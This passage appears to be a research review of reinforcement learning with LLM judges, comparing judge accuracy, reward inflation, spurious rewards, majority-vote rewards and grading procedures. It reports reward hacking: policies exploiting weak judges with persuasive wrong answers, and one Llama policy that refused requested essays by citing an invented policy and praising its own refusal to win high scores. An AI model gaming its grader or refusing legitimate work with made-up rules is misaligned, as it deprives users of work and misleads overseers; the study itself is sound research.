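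When the policies could reason normally, they solved 76–88% of the problems, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 12 points. The judge was still poor at rejecting wrong answers. In one run with Qwen3-4B, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but only about one answer in six was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the policy was already 89% accurate, acceptance ended 4 points below accuracy.

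We can therefore infer little from the 74-point gap about a policy that can already solve most of its problems. The gap is more relevant to tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where accuracy is low without any artificial restriction. For example, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems. About 30% of the programs passed hidden tests, but when the model judged them, the share it accepted was 27 percentage points higher. Zhou also generated 16 programs per problem and kept one that the judge accepted, if there was one. The gap between the share accepted and the share passing the tests grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share passing rose only from 27% to 29%. This experiment involved no training, but selection by a judge favors the same kinds of error as training would.

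In self-play with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. Acceptance did not rise in the other two runs.

### Two policies and eight judges

Wang trained policies with GRPO against separate, fixed judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang had first trained on 2,000 worked solutions. Wang ran 12 of the 16 possible combinations, two to four times each.

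The table shows acceptance and accuracy on 200 problems kept out of training. Depth is the rise in the FPR as a share of the largest rise possible. For the judge that accepted 31 pictures, the FPR rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The rise of 0.32, out of a possible 0.78, gives a depth of 0.41.

| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
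| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
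| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not exceed its starting value by more than 3.7 points at any evaluation, and it fell substantially with most of the weaker judges.

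These accuracy figures use the policy's most probable answer to each problem. Accuracy on the answers it sampled at random during training rose at first. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's sampled accuracy went from 50% to a peak of 72%. Wang checked four combinations after 50 steps and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer that was already its most probable. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy on new problems rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger, while the accuracy of their most probable answers rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points. A developer who tracked only sampled answers could mistake the greater consistency for new ability.

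### What the answer key achieved

Flat accuracy is evidence against a judge only if a better reward would have raised it. Wang repeated the training twice for each policy with the answer key as the reward, then tested the trained models on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were at least part of the reason it did not improve under them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so even a correct reward had no detectable benefit, and its flat accuracy under the best judge is not evidence against that judge. This policy may have been too weak to learn much more from the training, or 150 steps may have been too few.

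The smaller policy, by contrast, finished at 32% when trained with the answer key, but at 2%, 9% and 11% with the three judges that had the lowest AUCs. The training method alone evidently did not cause those collapses.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Judges with higher AUCs before training generally did better, as measured by a smaller depth. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), and within each family the larger judge had the smaller depth. But AUC predicted depth only roughly. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B started with almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, but their depths were 0.98 and 0.80.

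A judge with a high AUC might avoid accepting more incorrect answers during training because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. If only the judge's ability matters, the same judge could remain adequate as a developer improves the policy, but if the capability gap matters, the judge will become less reliable as the policy catches up.

Wang measured the lead as

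gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). With only two policies, the second term has only two values, so within each policy the gap ranks the judges exactly as AUC does. The explanations can be separated only by comparing one policy with the other. Depth had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but the interval for the difference between the correlations extended to zero.

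Wang also chose two comparisons before the relevant runs. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the lead determined how quickly FPR rose, the 3-billion-parameter judge's FPR should have risen no faster, but it got halfway to the maximum 3.5 times sooner. Both comparisons favor the judge's own ability as the explanation, but they cover only two pairs of judge-policy combinations, with a few runs each.

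The experiment also barely tested a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case that matters most for a non-expert grader. The only judge smaller than the policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%.

Raising a judge's score on a fixed test also doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to compare answers with a reference. After fine-tuning, it recognized 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But a policy trained with the fine-tuned model learned to exploit it. That policy's best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original model.

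### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Wang's judges wrote out no reasoning, and a judge that reasons first might be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues compared the two types on general requests such as essays and advice. They had gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses.

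Most policies trained with a judge that did not reason eventually got the maximum score from that judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Detailed rubrics and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the responses of the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it refused and claimed that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had requested. It used the same strategy throughout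 the more than 100 responses they inspected.

The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to responses designed to manipulate it, and further warnings did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares two models' responses, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy ranked just behind OpenAI's o3. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored much lower.

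Policies seem to have scored well with gpt-oss-120b only when their judge had been trained to imitate its reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without those examples agreed with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test almost as well as a judge trained on them (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained against it scored well only with that judge, not with gpt-oss-120b. This is possibly because a judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning picks up its weaknesses, so answers that wrongly get high scores from the small judge can get them from the large one too. If so, a stronger model is a poor check on the training when the judge learned from that model's reasoning.

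The experiment shows that two judges can agree more often because both make the same mistake. It does not measure how often a judge rewards wrong reasoning, because these requests had no correct answers.

### What the accepted wrong answers looked like

Liu and colleagues' policy got its scores by writing text aimed at the judge, but the wrong answers in the mathematics experiments looked like ordinary solutions. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers became shorter and were tidy but arithmetically wrong. Wang classified the first error in 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the scoring program had marked wrong. In 127 answers the error was in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity from the question. Most of the other 11 were correct answers that the program had misread or answers to problems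 with a doubtful answer key. An AI agent did the classification, so the exact counts are uncertain.

In one of the problems, Bernie buys two chocolates a week for $3 each, and the question is how much he would save in three weeks at a store that charges $2 each. The policy used the $3 price for both stores, correctly subtracted 6 from 6 and concluded that Bernie would save nothing. The Llama judge accepted the answer despite the wrong price for the second store.

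Solutions like this are persuasive errors, wrong answers of a kind that training has made more acceptable to the grader. Wen and colleagues' trained policies also produced them. A policy may already write such errors before training, and training can then make them more common. For another problem, Wang found two fluent but wrong answers that the policy had written before training, one of which the judge had accepted.

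Length is an unreliable warning sign. The wrong answers that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted averaged 124 tokens, while those it rejected averaged 146. But Zhou's Gemma policy wrote longer answers in the runs where acceptance rose, and 40–44% of its answers in those runs hit the length limit, up from 14% before training.

Empty or formulaic outputs also earn undeserved rewards, but any reader can see that they contain no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the policy's answers shrank to generic opening phrases of under 30 tokens. A 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them even though it had been given the correct answer. A simple filter could remove such outputs, but removing persuasive errors requires checking the mathematics.

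A high FPR can also mean that the judge no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the later stages of Wang's training, the Qwen3-0.6B judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that had been cut off before they were finished. A wrong answer does not need to be convincing to pass such a judge, and Wang's test with another judge supports this. When Llama-3.2-3B would have rejected the policy's original errors, it seldom accepted wrong answers that had passed the weakest Qwen2.5 judge. It accepted those that had passed the larger Qwen judges somewhat more often.

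### Larger models, harder problems and new questions

Zhou's and Wang's results come mostly from school word problems and policies of at most 14 billion parameters. Training was short, with two rounds in Zhou's main runs and 150 to 250 steps in Wang's, and each condition had between two and five runs. Most current judges are much more capable than the ones in these studies and can reason before giving a verdict. Still, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in the baseline for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics with a weaker judge, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

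How far a rewarded error spreads to new questions may depend on the task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the policies had mostly memorized individual wrong answers. The form of an answer did carry over, since policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

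Acceptance rose on new problems in the mathematics experiments, perhaps because a policy can reuse a worked solution's layout and way of arguing on any problem, while a one-word answer offers little to reuse. But Yue and Vance also penalized their policies for drifting from the starting model, which may have limited how much of what the policies learned carried over to new problems.

A judge's wrong rejections had a much larger effect on questions outside the training set when they were concentrated on one kind of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the Llama policy said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that were not in its training set. When the researchers prevented it from giving that reply, it named 94% of them correctly.

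## Training experiments in which a reward without answers works

In some experiments, unlike Zhou's and Wang's, policies became more accurate even though nobody gave the grader the correct answers. The grader may not have caused the improvement, since a policy can also improve in training for other reasons, for example by learning to use the required answer format or to give its usual answer more consistently.

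Two extra runs help to separate these effects. One uses the answer key as the reward, as Zhou and Wang did. The other assigns rewards at random, which shows how much the policy improves with no information about correctness. Researchers can attribute to the judge only the gain beyond that of the random run. They also need to repeat the experiment with a second model family, because random rewards have produced large gains in one family and hardly any in others.

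### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added to the model's accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The policy's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
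| A wrong answer that the policy often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A coin toss has a J of zero, so by Rad and colleagues' formula, using one as the reward should have changed nothing, and rewarding wrong answers should have done harm. With Llama and OLMo models, both rewards mostly brought no improvement, and some models got worse.

Shao and colleagues suspect that training brought out a habit Qwen already had. Before training, about 65% of its answers worked through the problem in Python code, although it could not run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training, about 90% or more of its answers contained code, even when a coin toss decided the reward.

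A random reward doesn't favor code, so something else in the training would have to. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which typically stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% in one round. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.85 never reaches its limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but the rule cuts off more of the upward pushes on the rare token. Behavior that is already common should therefore become more common.

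Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen-Math family, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, that model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply as the updates grew out of control.

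Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong policy. If n of the G answers to a problem are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a policy that gets more than half its answers right, this loss shrinks as n grows. But an answer key would have given the correct answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, so random rewards leave them with none on average. The formula can explain why random rewards do little damage to strong policies, but not why they improve them.

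Qwen may also have seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B did so in only 3.8% and 2.4% of cases. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

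Some of the gain may have come from making up for a bad prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that Qwen scored 19.4% higher on MATH-500 with a prompt containing irrelevant text than with its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat the improvement from better prompting alone, such as adding a few worked examples.

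Leaked test questions can't fully explain why such rewards work, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more task-focused data. In each of 16 repetitions, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

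The results varied widely between runs. When the earlier version had written the answers, one run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer without an answer key could not have known which of the 16 runs to keep, so the average better reflects what random rewards achieve.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a reward that adds 20 points to a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics test may contain no information about correctness.

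### A calibrated judge that matched the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran both controls. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems from the MATH collection. The reward was their judge's calibrated probability that an answer was correct. For comparison, they also used the token probabilities of the judge's base model, corrected on the same labelled answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Solved at least once in four attempts | Average length in tokens |
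|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

Training with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training with the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. Random rewards had no significant effect, so they can't account for the gain. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%.

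The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of the reward inflation seen in Wang's runs. The judge's AUC on the answers the policy wrote during training was 0.956. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of calibration. The token probabilities were about half as well calibrated on the policy's answers, but the policy trained with them was only 1.3 points worse, and the interval for that difference includes zero. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little for a better judge to distinguish.

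This judge was probably an expert on these problems. It had 26 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 1.7 billion. Like the policy, it was built on a Qwen model, and the training problems are old and public, so it may have memorized some of the answers and acted much like an answer key on those problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The policy, a smaller Qwen3 model, may have memorized problems too, but its small gain from random rewards suggests that memorization contributed little to its improvement.

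Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only one policy per reward, and two measurements of the same policy differed by about a point. Their company built the judge, which had no reference answers during training but relied on labelled answers for its calibration.

The judge did less well in a second experiment, on the hard problems for which its scores had been too high. Here the reward also included partial credit:

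reward = p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × progress

where p is the judge's probability that the answer is correct and progress is the share of steps it expects to come before the first error. After 50 steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. That gap could be chance, but the judge-trained policy was also behind on the training problems, with 19.6% correct in the last ten steps against 23.0%.

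The judge's overconfidence weakened the reward signal. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, whereas grading with the answer key would give a difference of 1. Some of the reward for wrong answers was partial credit. Still, the judge did not accept a larger share of wrong answers as training went on, so the policy apparently did not learn to exploit the judge within 50 steps.

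The highest score, 75.7%, came from combining the answer key with the judge's partial credit for failed attempts, but the improvement over the key alone was too small to be sure of. Partial credit can favor the attempt that got furthest even when all eight fail.

### What a policy takes from its grader to new questions

A policy trained by a knowledgeable grader might pick up some of the grader's knowledge. Yue and Vance tested how much of that knowledge carries over to questions outside the training set. In their 814 main runs, Qwen and Llama policies answered short factual questions. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

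What the policies learned from verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions. In the clearest test, the grader was a program that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, selected by a scrambling formula that left no pattern to learn. After training, the program accepted 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

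Correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with untrained ones that used a simple rule. The rule was to sample 32 answers to each new question and abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

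This makes sense for unrelated facts. Learning that one answer about a film's director is wrong doesn't help the policy work out who directed another film, and the grader isn't available when the new question arrives. The policy can use only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about that kind of question.

By contrast, a judge's doubts about a whole category strongly affected the policy's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance tested whether the twelve training answers about capitals of former states had caused the policy's later refusals. They replaced the judge with a program that copied one judge's rejections, then changed only the program's verdicts on those twelve answers. The table shows how many of the former-state capitals the policy had known it refused to give on new questions.

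| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For example, with none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. But the effect was just as large with a more lenient grader, where rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Llama still said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of new questions overall, so a developer who monitored only that rate would have missed the problem.

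Using more judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. The same happened with questions asking which country a place is in. Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the questions they had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42% for those trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

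### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

If so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a grader with no knowledge might do nearly as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question before training. If at least 20 agreed, they graded against that answer. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

The table compares this with three other graders. The scores are for new questions. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and "I don't know" counts as 50. The judge of similar size is Qwen3.5-9B, with its threshold set to accept about half of the untrained policy's answers. At its normal threshold, it accepted so many answers that the policies learned to answer every question.

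| Policy and questions | Untrained | Answer key | Own majority | Judge of similar size | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 50.7 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama, PopQA | 80.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
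| Llama, NQ-open | 61.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 65.2 |

On average, rewarding agreement with the policy's own majority answer did 0.2 points worse than rewarding agreement with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 worse to 0.7 better). This comparison somewhat overstates how well the majority reward works, because the NQ-open key was poor and rejected 37–39% of right answers. In four of six runs with that key, the Qwen policy ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, and the table omits those runs. Without the NQ-open rows, the majority reward did 1.2 points worse than the key.

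Most of that shortfall comes from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. Its answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so the threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. A threshold of 27 raised the score to the level reached with the answer key, but a developer needs some labelled answers to find the right threshold. Training with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher on average than training on the policy's own majority answer, so a grader's knowledge still helped.

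Zuo and colleagues had already used majority answers as rewards in mathematics, in a method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025). The policy trains on the test questions without their answers. An attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise, and the most common answer can change during training.

A reward for matching the majority answer can be correct far more often than the majority answer itself. Suppose the majority answer is correct on 37 of 100 problems. On the other 63, the policy never finds the correct answer, and its wrong answers are so scattered that the most common one makes up only an eighth of the attempts. The reward is wrong only for that eighth, which is about 8% of attempts across all 100 problems. The other 92% are rewarded correctly, mostly with a zero for a wrong answer.

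But if half the attempts at the 37 problems are correct, the policy's accuracy is 18.5%, and a grader that rejected everything would give 81.5% of attempts the right reward, which makes 92% less impressive. About 30% of the attempts that the majority reward accepts are wrong. On the 63 problems, the majority reward can only make a wrong answer more common, so any real improvement has to come from methods that training reinforces on the other 37.

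Other methods reward the policy's confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe several, including self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token are from uniform:

reward = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

U gives every possible token the same probability, π gives the policy's actual probabilities, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would earn 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 would earn 0.51. The formula doesn't use the problem's answer, so a confident mistake earns as much as an equally confident correct answer.

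He and colleagues show that majority and confidence rewards both sharpen the policy's initial preferences. This helps when the answers it initially favors are mostly correct and hurts when they are not. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended much more on the policy's initial preferences than on the training settings. The exception was training on small sets of problems, which avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong, so adapting a model to a short list of questions may be a fairly safe use of TTRL.

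Yue and Vance's own-majority runs didn't collapse either, but they lasted only 120 steps. Yue and Vance also fixed the majority answers before training and penalized the policy for drifting, and both measures may have helped prevent collapse.

The gains from majority rewards also depend on the model. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models but often brought no gain for Llama and OLMo. In their main experiment, majority rewards raised scores by only 5.7 points more than rewards assigned by coin toss.

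### Cheap judges with expert rubrics

Majority rewards need short answers that a program can compare. For longer responses, a rubric can supply the standard. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 policies to answer medical, legal and financial requests, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was, in the medical version,

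reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about other medication, and deducts 4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends the dangerous dose earns 1 of 8 possible points, or 0.125. The judge has to recognize the dose in the response but doesn't have to work out that the dose matters.

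Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained policies. Policies trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 0.01 lower than those trained with the best judge in each test, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They achieved 95% of the available improvement over no training. Grading 1,000 medical responses cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude.

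A judge's agreement with the three leading models poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Plesner and colleagues measured this agreement by F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the leading model also gave with the share of the leading model's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. On hard medical requests, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and trained one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1, but when it graded its own answers in training, its score ended lower than it started.

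Very low agreement was a more useful warning. Policies trained with the judge LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54, were weak, and the smallest one finished well below its starting score.

The experiments don't fully support the paper's title. Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with one of the three leading models as the judge, so they can't say how much is lost by using a cheap judge instead. They picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results and ran no controlled repeats, so some of its advantage could be luck. All the policies were Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters.

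The outcome also had no answer key. Two people reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts on medical criteria and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The three models might also share the cheap judges' weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' policy, which wrote refusals and then praised them, deceived even a judge not used in its training, and Plesner and colleagues didn't specifically test for such exploits.

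### Where the information about correctness came from

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a much larger model as the judge and calibrated it with a thousand labelled answers. Plesner and colleagues gave their judges rubrics that supplied much of the expertise. The majority rewards relied on what the policy already tended to get right. In each case, the reward contained information about correctness that a non-expert reading a single answer would not have had.

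A judge's size advantage alone doesn't explain which experiments succeeded. Wang's largest judge had 14 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, about the same ratio as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment. Its AUC before training, 0.885, was also close to the 0.89 that their judge had on hard problems. But Wang's judge accepted more and more wrong answers, and theirs did not. Wang trained for 150 steps with no penalty for drifting, while Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on the hard problems for 50 steps with a small penalty. The problems, policies and judges also differed, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

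The policies also started at different accuracies, which makes the results harder to compare. A policy that is right 72% of the time produces few wrong answers for training to reinforce, whereas Zhou's main policy was right only about 21% of the time. The hard-problem experiment is more informative because only 17% of its policy's answers were correct, but the experiment was short and had the weakest result.

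The graders closest in ability to the policy did noticeably worse. Qwen3 8B failed as its own judge even with an expert rubric. In Yue and Vance's table, the judge of similar size raised the Qwen policy's score on all three sets of questions but lowered Llama's on two. None of the successful experiments trained a policy on worked solutions graded by a judge of about its own ability while also including an answer-key run, a random run and more than one model family.

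## Experiments that change the grading procedure

In most of these training experiments, a judge read one answer and scored it. Researchers have also kept the same kinds of judge but changed the procedure, such as by having the judge solve the problem first or read a critic's objections. A better procedure would be most valuable to a grader who cannot solve the problem, but in several of these experiments the judge could solve it.

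### Answering before grading

Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when its instructions told it to solve each problem independently. Zhou then made the judge commit to an answer:

1. The judge reads the problem and the policy's answer.
2. It writes down its own final answer.
3. It compares the two and accepts the policy's answer only if they match.

On the same 128 problems, the false positive rate fell to 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much, and its J rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, the Qwen judge then accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

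The procedure also prevented nearly all false acceptances during training. In three runs where the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers and its verdicts served as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With a Gemma policy, a Qwen judge using the same procedure accepted about 0.5% of the wrong answers. The policies' accuracy stayed roughly flat in both experiments, so they didn't learn much mathematics from the training.

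Some of the improvement from committing first could come from the judge doing more work. Zhou's main policy and its judge were the same model, yet the policy solved about a fifth of the problems, while the judge solved 97% of the 128 when it had to commit to an answer. The policy had to answer without its reasoning mode, so the judge could presumably reason more. In the Gemma experiment, the judge could reason and use up to 2,048 tokens when it solved the problems itself, but had only 256 tokens when it scored an answer it had been shown.

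Having the judge work out its own solution first helps only if it can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on the 120 programming problems, where a judge selected from 16 programs per problem, by making the judge sketch its own algorithm before judging. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap between the share of selected programs it accepted and the share that passed the hidden tests fell from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. It reached 66 points when this judge had to write a complete program instead of a sketch.

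For short answers, a grader who commits to an answer first ends up marking responses against its own solutions, so the procedure helps little when the grader can solve few of the problems.

### Taking a vote

A majority vote of several mediocre judges may be little better than the best single judge if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a vote with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

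The loss can be expressed as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise this toward 1/0.39, or about 2.6, but never above it.

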